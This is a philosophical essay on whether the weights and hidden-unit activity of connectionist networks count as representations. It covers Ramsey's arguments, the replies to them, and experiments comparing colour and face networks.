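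The clusters look harder to dismiss, because a doorbell wire has nothing like them. Elman, for example, analysed patterns of hidden activity and concluded that the network solved its task by developing complex distributed representations of grammar. Ramsey seems to have regarded clusters as an elaborate case of responding to the input, since his 2007 book puts its diagram of NETtalk's activation space in the chapter on states that respond to stimuli. Presumably he thought that if one response to one input is not a representation, neither are similar responses to similar inputs.

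A coin sorter gives some support to this. Coins roll along a rail and drop through the first slot that is wide enough, which sorts them by value. That distinction matters to us, but the machine works by width, and we can explain everything it does without mentioning money. NETtalk's clusters for vowels and consonants could be like that. But some of its clusters are nearer to each other than others, and for the consonants the distances follow similarity of sound. The doorbell and the coin sorter don't settle whether such a match between relations is enough for representation.

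O'Brien and Opie think it is enough, so they count patterns of hidden activity as representations. Yet they agree with Ramsey that these patterns don't explain how a network performs its task. Their example is a network, designed by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, that sorts light into colours. It has 61 input units for the strength of the reflected light at 5-nanometre intervals from 400 to 700 nanometres, three hidden units, and one output unit each for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. After training on 523 measured spectra, the network classified more than 90% of them correctly.

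O'Brien and Opie trained a series of networks with three hidden units each, few enough that the activation space can be drawn. In each network, the hidden patterns for the different colours were points in regions that a flat plane could separate, which makes it easy to get to the right output. But the weights between the input and the hidden units had put the points in those regions. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the hidden patterns are "the products, not the source, of processing", and that their contents therefore do not shape it.

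This is only partly right, because the hidden patterns are products of the first stage but also the input to the second. O'Brien and Opie admit in a footnote that relations among the patterns affect what happens downstream, and add that the weights fix those relations. That is true, but the relations are still causes even though the weights produce them. Their point does show why the half of Ramsey's argument about the weights is the more important one. We can't explain how the network turns light into colour names without saying something about the weights, and describing the regions in activation space doesn't provide that information.

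The answer about relays isn't specific to connectionist networks. The philosopher William Bechtel told Ramsey at the time that if the arguments worked, they would count against the representations in a much wider range of theories. Bechtel meant this as an objection, but Ramsey accepted the consequence and took it as a sign that researchers were using the word "representation" too freely.

### Dynamical rather than computational

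If computation requires representation, and a network's representations explain nothing, then saying that the network computes is a poor explanation of its behaviour. According to O'Brien and Opie, Ramsey drew this conclusion near the end of the paper and recommended viewing connectionist explanations of cognition as dynamical rather than computational.

A dynamical explanation describes a system by quantities that change over time and the equations that govern the change. The usual example is the solar system, where the positions and speeds of the planets at one moment determine those at the next. In the 1990s some cognitive scientists wanted to explain thinking this way. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes two of them, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who wrote in 1995 that the cognitive system is a structure of "mutually and simultaneously influencing change" and does not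 manipulate static representational structures one after another. They considered dynamical and computational systems fundamentally different in kind.

This description suits some connectionist networks much better than others. In Elman's recurrent network, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the network traces a path through activation space as it processes a sentence, and one can study the path's shape. In NETtalk, activity passes from input to output once for each letter, so its parts don't influence each other simultaneously. One can still write down its equations, but a computational description would use the same ones.

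The recommendation also depends on the premise that there is no computation without representation. O'Brien and Opie accept this premise, but they discuss David Chalmers, who does not. For Chalmers, a computation is an abstract specification of causal organisation. A physical system performs it if one can group the system's physical states so that they cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can accept everything Ramsey says about representation and still hold that networks compute.

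O'Brien and Opie object that on this view every physical system computes something, including intestines and cups of tea, so calling a system computational no longer identifies what is special about intelligent systems. Chalmers had replied that digestion does implement some computation, but that this isn't what makes it digestion, whereas a system thinks because it implements the right kind of computation. Whoever is right, Ramsey's inference from "not representational" to "not computational" needs a theory of computation, which the argument about weights and hidden units does not provide.

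### A test: the tug-of-war network

The two-switch network is too small to test the argument properly. It has only four possible inputs, so it never receives a new one, and each of its parts has a separate job. We need a network that stores what it has learned across all its weights and also succeeds on new inputs.

Suppose that four people, Ana, Bo, Cy and Di, pull on a rope with forces of 13, 8, 6 and 3 units, and that the forces of people on the same side simply add up. The network's task is to predict by how much the left side out-pulls the right. It has four input units and one output unit, with no hidden units and no bias, and its output is just the weighted sum of the inputs:

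$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

Each person has a distributed code over the four input units, for instance 1110 for Ana and 1101 for Bo. The code for a match is the sum of the codes of the people on the left minus the sum of the codes of the people on the right. Ana against Bo is therefore (0, 0, 1, −1).

The network learns from only four matches: Ana against Bo (a lead of 5 for the left), Bo against Cy (2), Cy against Di (3), and Ana against Bo and Cy together (−1, so Ana narrowly loses). To get all four right, the weights must satisfy

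$$w_3 - w_4 = 5,\quad w_2 - w_3 = 2,\quad w_1 - w_2 = 3,\quad -w_1 - 2w_4 = -1$$

These equations have exactly one solution, which is 7, 4, 2 and −3. Training that removes the error has to end there.

| Person | Code | Weights that the code selects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1110 | 7 + 4 + 2 | 13 |
| Bo | 1101 | 7 + 4 − 3 | 8 |
| Cy | 1011 | 7 + 2 − 3 | 6 |
| Di | 0111 | 4 + 2 − 3 | 3 |

Four people can form 25 matches, not counting swaps of the two sides. The network has learned from four of them and also gets the other 21 right. For example, Cy and Di against Bo gives the input (0, 0, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. This is correct, since Cy and Di together out-pull Bo by 1, although each would lose to Bo alone.

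Ramsey's description of superposition fits this network well. No weight equals anyone's strength. Each weight helps determine the strengths of three people, and each person's strength depends on three weights. The best we can say is that the 7 stands for a third of everyone's combined strength, minus Di's strength, which is correct but useless.

But the last column has one sum for each person, and each sum equals that person's pull. The sums can even change separately. Suppose Di takes up rowing and now pulls with a force of 6. Changing the weights by −2, 1, 1 and 1 raises Di's sum from 3 to 6 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the network has "learned" a single fact through a change to every weight.

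So something in the weights could have a content of its own even if no single weight does. The claim in the passage on superposition is that no *particular* weight encodes a particular command, and the argument about dispositions concerns all the weights at once. Neither covers combinations of some of the weights. Recent work on computation doesn't privilege single weights either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) starts from Chalmers's idea that implementing a computation means having suitable parts with the right causal relations among them, and proposes a precise notion of causal abstraction to define this correspondence. Whether a sum of weights is a suitable part depends on whether changing it has the effects that the more abstract description predicts. Di's sum meets this condition, since raising it by 3 moves the output by 3 in every match that Di takes part in.

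Do we need contents to explain why the network succeeds on new matches? We can use the arithmetic alone to predict an output of 1 for Cy and Di against Bo, but not to show that 1 is the *right* answer, because the arithmetic covers only the network and not the people pulling the rope. To explain the success, we have to add that the sums of weights equal the people's strengths and that strengths add up. We can also explain how the equality arose. The true strengths satisfy the four training matches, and only one set of weights satisfies them, so the sums had to equal the strengths.

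A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that the explanation never uses the word "represents". It uses an equality between something in the network and something in the world, plus an account of training. In that sense Ramsey's conclusion survives the test, but only if we keep the equality. The weights and the arithmetic alone would not explain why the network does well on matches it wasn't trained on. Many defenders of representation would answer that by "represents" they mostly meant an equality of this sort, which the network's success depends on.

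A second network could store the four training results separately, with one hidden unit for each match. Each hidden unit responds only to its own match, and its connection to the output supplies the result. This network also gets all four training matches right, but its output is 0 for every other match, so it can't predict new ones. By the standard that Ramsey took from classical rules, it is still the better candidate for having representations, because each output weight has one function and one obvious content ("Ana beats Bo by 5"). The network with superimposed weights can predict new matches, but nothing about its weights taken one at a time explains why.

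The tug-of-war network is an easy case, though. It has a single layer, its output is a plain sum, and it has as many weights as there are people. If a fifth person joined with the code 1111, the network would have to assign that person a strength of 10, the sum of all four weights. Correcting this would change the network's predictions about someone else. In a network with hidden layers and nonlinear activation functions, there may be no simple sums to find, so Ramsey might well be right about NETtalk.

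It takes an experiment to find out whether separately trained networks have anything in common, and comparing their weights one at a time is a poor one. O'Brien and Opie trained twenty colour networks of the same design from different random starting weights and correlated the hidden-layer weights of every pair, 190 pairs in all. The correlations scattered around zero. This is weak evidence that the networks have nothing in common, because two networks could contain the same three hidden units in a different order, and a weight-by-weight comparison could easily miss it. O'Brien and Opie then examined all 61 weights leading into a hidden unit as one object, and they based their reply to Ramsey on what they found.

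## Replies to the 1997 argument, 2000 to 2007

Ramsey's argument holds only if nobody has a good reason for calling a network's weights or hidden units representations. Some respondents tried to give such a reason. The philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt instead asked what it means to say that an explanation needs representations.

### Possible and true explanations

In 2003, Von Eckardt applied to internal representations a distinction between what a possible explanation needs and what the true explanation needs. For example, a possible explanation of why the pavement is wet in the morning doesn't need rain, because a street-cleaning lorry would also have left it wet. But if it did rain, the true explanation has to mention the rain.

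She concludes that possible explanations don't need representations, whether the system is connectionist or not. Including other systems creates a problem for Ramsey, who had used classical programs as his example of systems in which representations do explain something. For example, we can describe a program that turns any sentence of the form "p and q" into p without supposing that the sentences mean anything. It finds the string "and" and copies whatever is to the left, and that description predicts every output. O'Brien and Opie borrow a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to make this point, calling digital computers syntactic engines that behave as if they were semantic engines. So if representations pass the test only when no possible explanation could do without them, the clearest cases of representation fail too, and an argument that relies on the test proves too much.

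Ramsey can avoid this by talking about benefit rather than need, as the 1997 paper mostly does. On that reading, we learn something by treating a line of a program as a rule, but not by treating one of NETtalk's weights as one. But then it matters what we learn in the program's case. Ramsey's answer was that the line is a separate structure with its own effect. That can't be enough, since the same is true of a car's fuel pump.

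O'Brien and Opie suggest a better answer: programmers choose rules that fit what the symbols mean. A rule that turned "p or q" into p would be just as easy to write as one that turns "p and q" into p, but it would often turn truths into falsehoods. To explain why the program has the second rule and not the first, we have to mention what "and" and "or" mean. This answer is less convenient for Ramsey, because training a network on correct answers also selects some ways of processing over others for giving the right results, even though nobody writes the network's rules. If that kind of history justifies talk of content in programs, it is not obvious why it shouldn't in networks.

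Von Eckardt thinks it quite likely that true explanations need representations, but adds that examining an explanation's form is not enough to show this. Her reply therefore weakens Ramsey's argument without establishing that any network represents anything.

The distinction between a possible explanation and the true one is also less useful for artificial networks than for people. Nobody fully knows how a person pronounces "city", so an account without representations might be possible but not true. With NETtalk, anyone can inspect every weight, and the arithmetic is the true explanation of why a given output unit has a given activation. If representations are needed to explain anything in NETtalk, it must be something the arithmetic doesn't explain, such as why the network is usually right about words it wasn't trained on.

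### Comparing networks by distances

The colour networks used in the other replies come from a different dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a pattern of hidden-unit activation depends on its position in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions can be compared only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes have the same meaning. But sameness of meaning was what Churchland was trying to explain. The activation spaces of two networks with different numbers of hidden units don't even have the same number of axes.

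Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the axes don't matter, only the distances between points. Their method is to give both networks the same $m$ inputs, measure the distance between every two hidden patterns in each network, and correlate the two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances:

$$s(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

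Here $x_i$ is the hidden pattern for input $i$ in network X, and $y_i$ is the pattern for the same input in network Y. Suppose X has one hidden unit, with activations of 0.1 for red, 0.2 for orange and 0.5 for blue. Y has two hidden units, and its patterns for the same colours are (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9). The distances from red to orange, red to blue and orange to blue are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 in X, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 in Y. The two sets of distances are proportional, so the score is 1, although no unit in X matches a unit in Y. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging one set of points doesn't change the score.

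Laakso and Cottrell coded each light spectrum in four ways for their colour networks. The simplest code kept every fifth reading from the original 61, whereas the version O'Brien and Opie describe uses all 61 as inputs. The strangest code was the spectrum's serial number in the data file, which carried some information about colour because the file was sorted by colour. For each code, they trained five networks starting from different random weights.

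The scores between networks with the same code were all above 0.87. Networks with different codes also scored above 0.8, except those that had only serial numbers, which scored somewhat lower. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated a later and larger version of these experiments and got similar results. In that version, distances in the hidden layer correlated at only about 0.2 with distances between the inputs, so the hidden layer did not simply reproduce the layout of the spectra.

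These results, like the clusters that the three NETtalk networks shared, count against the 1990 claim that networks storing the same information have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. They are harder to use against the 1997 argument about weights, because they concern only patterns of activity in the hidden units.

### Weights in the shape of a spectrum

O'Brien and Opie found no match between the individual weights of their twenty colour networks, so they turned to what they call fan-ins. A fan-in is the list of all the weights leading into one hidden unit. In a colour network it has 61 entries, one for each wavelength, so one can plot it as a curve, like a spectrum.

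For this part of the study they made the task smaller. They trained a series of networks, each with three hidden units, on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. Then they plotted the fan-ins next to the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they display, which they call typical, each fan-in has roughly the shape of the average spectrum of a different colour.

The shape matters because of the way a hidden unit combines its inputs. Apart from the bias, its total input is the dot product of the fan-in $w$ and the spectrum $x$:

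$$w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ between the spectrum and the fan-in is zero when the spectrum is an exact multiple of the fan-in, and grows as their shapes become less alike. So among spectra of the same length $\lVert x\rVert$, the one most like the fan-in produces the largest total. O'Brien and Opie conclude that each fan-in works as a filter for inputs of a particular shape, and that a hidden unit's activity reflects how similar the input is to that unit's filter.

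The condition about length is important, as an example with only three wavelengths shows:

| Surface | Reflected light (short, middle, long) | Total with fan-in (1, 2, 6) | Total with fan-in (−2, −1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Blue | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| White | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |

The two fan-ins have the same shape when plotted as curves, because the second is the first with 3 subtracted from every weight. Both produce a larger total for red than for blue, but the first produces its largest total for white, because a white surface reflects more light. Only the second is a filter for red. So the shape of a fan-in, which O'Brien and Opie compare, doesn't determine what the hidden unit will do. This matters here because the colour samples vary a lot in lightness.

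O'Brien and Opie answer Ramsey's point about superposition directly. They can accept it because their vehicle is a hidden unit's fan-in, a group of 61 weights, rather than a single weight or the whole set. The relative sizes of these weights match the relative amounts of light across a typical red (or green, or blue) spectrum. On their view, this match both gives the fan-in its content and determines how strongly the hidden unit responds. They define a computation as a causal process that the contents of its vehicles help to shape, so they conclude that the network computes.

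This last step depends on their theory of content, on which a vehicle represents something if its parts are related to one another much as the parts of that thing are. Someone who rejects the theory can accept everything said about the filter without taking this step. The holes of a wall socket match the pins of a plug, which explains why the plug fits, but nobody concludes that the socket represents plugs.

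The training method gives another reason for caution. In back-propagation, the change to the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ is

$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\varepsilon \sum_c \delta_{j,c}\, x_{i,c}$$

where $x_{i,c}$ is the activation of input $i$ for example $c$, and $\delta_{j,c}$ measures how the error on that example would change if the total input to the hidden unit rose slightly. For a given hidden unit and example, $\delta$ is the same for all 61 weights. Each round of training therefore adds a mixture of the training spectra to the fan-in, with some spectra counting positively and others negatively. After training, the fan-in consists of its random starting values plus a mixture of spectra.

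This partly supports O'Brien and Opie's claim that networks acquire the resemblance gradually during training, because it shows how that can happen. But it also means that any network trained this way would be expected to show some likeness between fan-ins and spectra, whether or not that likeness makes it successful. A mixture also doesn't have to look like any one colour. For example, "red minus green" would be a useful filter too, though it has the shape of neither red nor green.

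Their evidence is thin in other ways. They show only one network and compare the curves by eye, without measuring how close the match is or how close it would be by chance. They also didn't alter a fan-in's shape to see whether the network would perform worse. And the task was about as easy as it could be, with three colours and three hidden units, so each unit could specialise in one colour.

Townsend, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, looked at networks that sort spectra into five colours. In two networks with five hidden units, some of the fan-ins resembled an average spectrum and others didn't. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units there was no clear resemblance, and some of the curves were erratic. The failure with three hidden units is the most awkward, because O'Brien and Opie's paper set out to explain a network with three hidden units and five colours. Three fan-ins can't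 match five average spectra one to one. Townsend suggests that the typical spectra may be spread across the fan-ins in complicated combinations, as one would also expect from the training rule. These comparisons were also made by eye, and covered only a handful of networks.

O'Brien and Opie have shown that the weights of a simple network can have a structure worth describing, which Ramsey missed in his survey of the options. This refutes the claim that there is never such a level of description. But they don't explain how connectionist networks compute in general, although the title of their paper implies that they do.

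### Clusters and new inputs

Ramsey's other target was hidden units. In the doctoral thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea proposed that the vehicles of content in a hidden layer are clusters of points in activation space. A version appeared in *Mind & Language* in 2007. In its abstract on PhilArchive, Shea argues that a standard explanation in connectionism is correct only if these clusters have content.

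Shea thought that earlier discussions were wrong to start with single hidden units. If each hidden unit stands for some feature, the features are usually strange and disjunctive and differ from one network to the next. Shea wanted a representational vehicle that networks with different weights could share, that was part of how they actually work, and that helped explain their success with inputs outside the training set.

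Shea's clusters are groups of hidden-layer activation patterns that are close to each other and far from the rest, counting only the patterns for training examples that the trained network gets right. How close they must be depends on the overall spread of the patterns in that network.

Shea points out that the closeness of hidden patterns affects what the network does, and is not just something a person sees in the plot. The next layer applies the same weights to every hidden pattern, so patterns that are close together produce similar totals there, whatever those weights are. Distant patterns can also produce the same output, but only with certain weights. In the two-switch network, for example, the hidden patterns for both switches off and both switches on are the furthest apart, yet both leave the output off.

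Shea's argument depends on new inputs, so the two-switch network, which never receives one, gives him no reason to talk of content. Suppose NETtalk receives a word that wasn't in its training set. The pattern on its input units may be new, so at that level the new input has nothing to do with the old ones. But the hidden pattern may fall into an existing cluster, say one that contains vowels. From there on, the network processes it much as it processed the vowels it was trained on. This explains why the network does the same thing as before, but not why doing so is *correct*. To explain that, according to Shea, we have to add that the new input shares a property with the old ones, that it falls into the cluster because of this property, and that the property is relevant to the task. Here the property is being a vowel, and the cluster then represents that the current input has it.

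The account allows for mistakes. If a consonant in an unusual spelling lands in the vowel cluster, the hidden layer has misrepresented it, and the output will probably be wrong too. The account also rules out some ascriptions of content. Shea retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. It failed badly on a new batch because the original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had picked up the difference in light. Its success in training didn't depend on a property relevant to tanks, so we shouldn't say that it represented tanks.

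The tank case also gives Ramsey a way to respond. We explain the failure by saying that the network was sensitive to light, which doesn't require anything in the network to represent light. Ramsey could explain NETtalk's success in the same way, by saying that it is sensitive to whether a letter is sounded as a vowel. Similarly, a coin sorter handles a newly minted coin correctly because the coin has the same width as the old ones. This explanation mentions a property of the coin without ascribing content to the slot, which counts against Shea's claim that an explanation that mentions properties of the examples themselves has to ascribe content to the network's states.

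Shea could reply that nobody trained the coin sorter, whereas the clusters formed because training favoured correct answers. This does make it less of an accident that the clusters line up with properties that matter to the task. But the standard of correctness comes from outside, because Shea assumes that the output units represent what the modeller says they do and derives the contents of the hidden clusters from that. The account explains how content could spread to the hidden layer from an output layer that already has it, but another theory would have to explain where the output's content comes from.

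Shea's proposal is most convincing as a reason to describe networks in terms of clusters. Such a description applies to many networks with different weights, and it provides information about new inputs that a list of activations doesn't. Ramsey could accept this, since a description can be abstract without being representational. He and Shea disagree about whether a cluster that reliably forms in response to vowels, and helps to produce the right sounds for them, thereby represents vowels.

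Clusters can also be hard to separate in practice. Shea describes them as discrete groups with space between them, but in some of the colour networks that Townsend trained, neighbouring groups had no clear gap, and many points were crowded along the edges of the activation space. Azhar's 2016 proposal, which Townsend discusses, avoids this problem by drawing the boundaries where the network's output changes, but the resulting regions contain large areas that no real input reaches. A network can also do well on new inputs without any clusters. The tug-of-war network, which has no hidden layer, is an example.

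### Do the relations between clusters matter?

Shea thinks the content of a cluster depends on which examples fall into it, not on its distance from other clusters. O'Brien and Opie, like Churchland, think the distances give the patterns their content. Townsend set out to test this with 660 networks, each with between two and 25 hidden units, that judged either the hue, the lightness or the saturation of a colour from its spectrum. For each category, such as red, Townsend averaged the hidden-unit patterns to get a typical point, then compared the distances between these points across networks.

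| Comparison of distances | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Typical points, networks with the same task and data | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| All points, networks with the same task and data | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| All points, networks with different tasks but the same data | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Typical points against a standard model of human colour judgements | 0.89 to 0.97 |

The standard model of hue is a circle on which red, yellow, green, blue and purple are equally spaced. Nobody had trained the networks to put purple nearer to red than to green, yet their typical points were arranged roughly as the hues are on the circle. Townsend takes this to support O'Brien and Opie and to contradict Shea, whose account leaves out a striking regularity.

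The regularity is real, but the correlations make it look stronger than it is. Five points have only ten distances between them, and if the points are equally spaced on a circle, those distances take just two values, one for neighbours and one for the rest. Part of the arrangement was also present in the inputs. When Townsend averaged the spectra by category, the distances between the averages correlated with those in the hidden layer at 0.76 to 0.88. More importantly, the task doesn't depend on the distances between categories, since the output layer only has to separate red from purple. Townsend describes some of this information as unexploited. Shea can therefore accept that the layout is consistent but deny that it has anything to do with what the clusters represent.

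Townsend's experiments with faces in fact fit Shea's account better. These networks learned to recognise the people in two sets of photographs, and they were right about 91% to 99% of the photographs held back for testing. Among those with 5 to 25 hidden units, the distances between the typical points for different people correlated at only 0.07 from one network to another. Each network had put the people in a different arrangement, and all of them did the task well. The separate clusters were enough. (With 80 hidden units the arrangements did agree, at about 0.8.)

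The face networks also revealed a weakness in comparing networks by distances. When Townsend included every photograph, as Laakso and Cottrell had done with every spectrum, the same small networks scored 0.83 on one set of photographs and 0.74 on the other, even though they arranged the people differently. The scores were probably high because every successful network places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. In the set with eight photographs each of ten people, 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person twice. This shared grouping can raise the correlation even if the networks have nothing else in common. Some of the similarity among Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks may likewise just reflect that they had all learned to sort the same five colours.

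Neuroscientists now use much the same method to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. They call it representational similarity analysis, after Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini's *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008). In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues tested it on two artificial systems that they knew worked differently. In one system, the similarity of two items depended on the distance between their features. In the other, it depended only on the angle between them, so (1, 1) and (5, 5) would count as identical. The two systems' distances were highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles, because items that were far apart also differed in angle. On a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where this didn't hold, the correlation between the same two systems was low.

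A high score therefore doesn't show that two networks respond to the same properties of their inputs, let alone that their hidden states represent those properties. To find out what a network responds to, researchers have to vary the properties separately, for example by giving the tank network photographs of tanks taken in the afternoon.

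## The job description challenge of 2007

The replies to the 1997 paper mostly identified something in a network that might have content, such as a fan-in shaped like a spectrum or a cluster of hidden patterns. They focused less on what such a thing must do to count as a representation. Ramsey made this the main question of the 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, which also extends the argument from connectionist networks to cognitive science in general.

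The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, corrects the 1997 paper's question about explanatory work by asking about "explanatory work qua representation", meaning the work that a thing does because it is a representation. Suppose somebody claims that representations cause most illnesses, but the "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria doing what they usually do. The germs explain the illnesses very well, but it would be silly to call them representations for that reason. Likewise, removing a hidden unit often changes a network's output, so hidden units clearly help to explain what the network does, but that alone isn't a reason to call them representations.

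The correction makes Ramsey's conclusion stronger. He now holds that if treating a state as a representation explains nothing, that typically shows it isn't one. The brass "EXIT" sign that props a door open is still a sign, even though its meaning doesn't help hold the door, because people read it on other occasions. By contrast, only the researchers who analyse the network read a hidden unit, and their reading doesn't affect the network's output. So if a hidden unit doesn't work as a representation inside the network, it is hard to see what else could make it one.

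### Pumps, sponges and compasses

In most sciences, researchers can say what the things they postulate do. Biologists, for example, first worked out what genes were supposed to do and then looked for molecules that did it. Saying what a representation does is harder, because informing somebody or standing for something isn't a physical process like pumping ions.

Everyday representations don't help much in explaining inner ones, because they all have users. Driftwood on an uninhabited beach may happen to lie in the shape of a map, but it represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the way. If inner representations need users in the same sense, a theory of the mind has to put a map-reader inside the head and then explain what goes on inside the map-reader's head. Dennett described this regress in 1978.

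Ramsey's job description challenge is to say, in physical or computational terms, what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. An answer can fail by assuming an interpreter inside the system, like someone reading a map. It can also fail by describing a physical process that isn't representing. Suppose a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ, but explains that it works by absorbing a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has found something more like a sponge. Ramsey thinks many theories in cognitive science make a similar mistake, calling states representations when they do some other job. He also worries that if the job is defined too loosely, representations will turn up everywhere.

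Explaining how a representation gets its content does not answer the challenge, though the two are easily confused. A compass needle means what it does because its position depends on magnetic north, but it functions as a representation because people look at it to find out which way they are facing. Somebody could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone uses a compass to navigate.

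Philosophers had mostly worked on content. Ramsey thinks function is more urgent for scientists, who can say that their theory needs a state that does a certain representational job and leave others to work out how the state gets its content. But if scientists can't say what the job is, there is no reason to think that the theory is about representations at all. By this standard, Churchland's proposal that a hidden pattern gets its content from its position in activation space is at best half of what a connectionist needs.

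Ramsey asks whether there is an explanatory benefit in describing some inner element of a system as a representation, and whether, and if so how, that element functions as one in a "sufficiently robust or recognizable manner". He sets aside the questions of whether we can or must describe a system as having representations, because their answers are trivial. We can describe any system that way, since we can describe even a rock as acting on the belief that it needs to sit very still. We never have to, because a description in terms of physics is always available.

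Ramsey declines to define what makes a role recognisably representational, because he thinks that every neat definition fails. The computer scientist Allen Newell, for example, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process, when it takes X as input, behaves in a way that depends on Y. By this definition, a beer would designate your dinner, because how you digest the beer depends on what you have already eaten. Ramsey suspects that "representation" is like "game", a word for many loosely similar things with no common essence. He instead finds out what a theory's "representations" are supposed to do and then asks whether we would naturally call that representing.

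### Four notions and two passes

Ramsey sorts the notions of representation in cognitive science by the reason theorists give for saying that something serves as one.

| Notion | Reason for calling a state a representation | Where Ramsey mainly finds it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | It is the input or output of a step in a larger task | Classical theories | Passes |
| Structural | It is part of a model that the system uses | Classical theories | Passes |
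| Receptor | What it is about reliably causes it | Connectionism, neuroscience | Fails |
| Tacit | The system as a whole is disposed to perform correctly | Connectionism and other newer theories | Fails |

Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, illustrates the input-output notion with multiplying 23 by 57. A machine can do this by adding 57 to a running total 23 times, giving 57, 114, 171 and eventually 1,311. The machine handles only numerals, or electrical states that serve as numerals. But if we explain its multiplying by saying that one of its parts *adds*, we have to treat that part's inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. Anyone who explains a task by dividing it into smaller tasks of this kind is therefore committed to representations inside the machine. Tonneau adds that Ramsey later doubts whether these states really play a representational role.

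Garzón and Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, object that few abilities break up so neatly. Recognising a face has no obvious parts that correspond to the additions, and different people may do it by different steps. This limits how widely the notion applies, but the notion also seems to cover some connectionist networks, which is a problem for Ramsey. The two-switch network is clearly connectionist, and it breaks its task up as neatly as the multiplying machine does. One hidden unit works out whether at least one switch is on, the other whether both are, and the output unit combines the results. If the running total in the multiplying machine is a representation, the activations of these hidden units seem to be representations too.

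Ramsey's example of a structural representation is a family tree. To work out how the members of a large family are related, you could write down their names and draw arrows between them for relations such as "married to" and "child of". You could then follow the arrows to find relations that nobody told you about. If Bob is the brother of Jim, and Jim is the father of Mary, then Bob is Mary's uncle.

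A machine could do the same with meaningless labels, following a rule that whenever one item is the F of a second, and the second is the G of a third, the first is the H of the third. Nothing inside the machine understands what an uncle is. Its answers about the family are still right because the labels and arrows are arranged in the same way as the people and their relationships. On Ramsey's view, each label stands in for a person, which is recognisably a representational job.

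Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, lists several long-standing philosophical objections to explaining representation by matching structures. If a map matches a country in structure, the country also matches the map, but the country doesn't represent the map. Matches are also easy to find. The letters of Sprevak's car registration match the letters of his dog's name in structure, but neither represents the other. And a crude map of the United Kingdom represents the United Kingdom even if it gets the structure quite wrong.

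Ramsey can answer the first two complaints by appealing to use. Tonneau explains that a rat's inner map of a maze may match all kinds of things, but it represents the maze because the rat uses it to navigate the maze. The complaint about the crude map is harder to answer. Sprevak himself thinks Ramsey didn't need a theory of content here. A system may use a model in place of the world while the parts of the model get their content in some other way, such as from their causes.

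Ramsey rejects tacit representations for the same reason he rejects the weights as representations: he thinks a disposition isn't a representation. If it were, a copying machine would know how to collate paper, and a vase would represent that it breaks when hit hard enough. He also doubts that it makes sense to say that exactly the same weights store many distinct contents. The tug-of-war network shows that it can make sense, since four different sums over the same weights equal the strengths of four different people. Garzón and Rodríguez make a similar reply using O'Brien and Opie's fan-ins, which group the weights by the hidden unit they feed into.

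### Dretske's receptors and the firing pin

Most of the controversy has been about receptors. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, describes a family of receptor notions popular in neuroscience, connectionist modelling and the study of animal cognition. Neuroscientists often call receptor states detectors. Standard examples are cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies. Ramsey thinks modellers use the same notion when they say that a hidden unit represents whatever makes it active.

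Reliable causation can't be enough by itself to make something a representation. Water and oxygen reliably make iron rust, but rust doesn't represent them. The view also gives representations odd contents: the frog's cells respond to air-gun pellets as well as to flies, so they would represent "fly or pellet".

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered what Ramsey considers the best defence of the notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske's 1981 theory started from a kind of connection taken from the mathematical theory of information, and also appealed to function. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), function has a larger role. Put in steps, a state represents something on this account if:

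1. The state depends on some condition in a lawlike way. Certain cells in the frog's brain fire when a small dark thing moves nearby, which in a pond usually means a fly.
2. The state helps to cause some behaviour. The cells set off a flick of the tongue.
3. The state came to have this effect *because* it depends on the condition. Frogs whose tongues responded to these cells caught more flies, so natural selection kept the connection. (In other animals, learning can do the same.)

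When all three hold, the state's function is to indicate the condition. This gives a more sensible content, since frogs have these cells because of flies, not pellets. It also allows for mistakes, because a cell that fires at a pellet fails to do what it is supposed to do, just as a heart can fail to pump. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls this the most popular way of explaining error. Content also seems to matter to behaviour, since the cells are connected to the tongue because they indicate flies.

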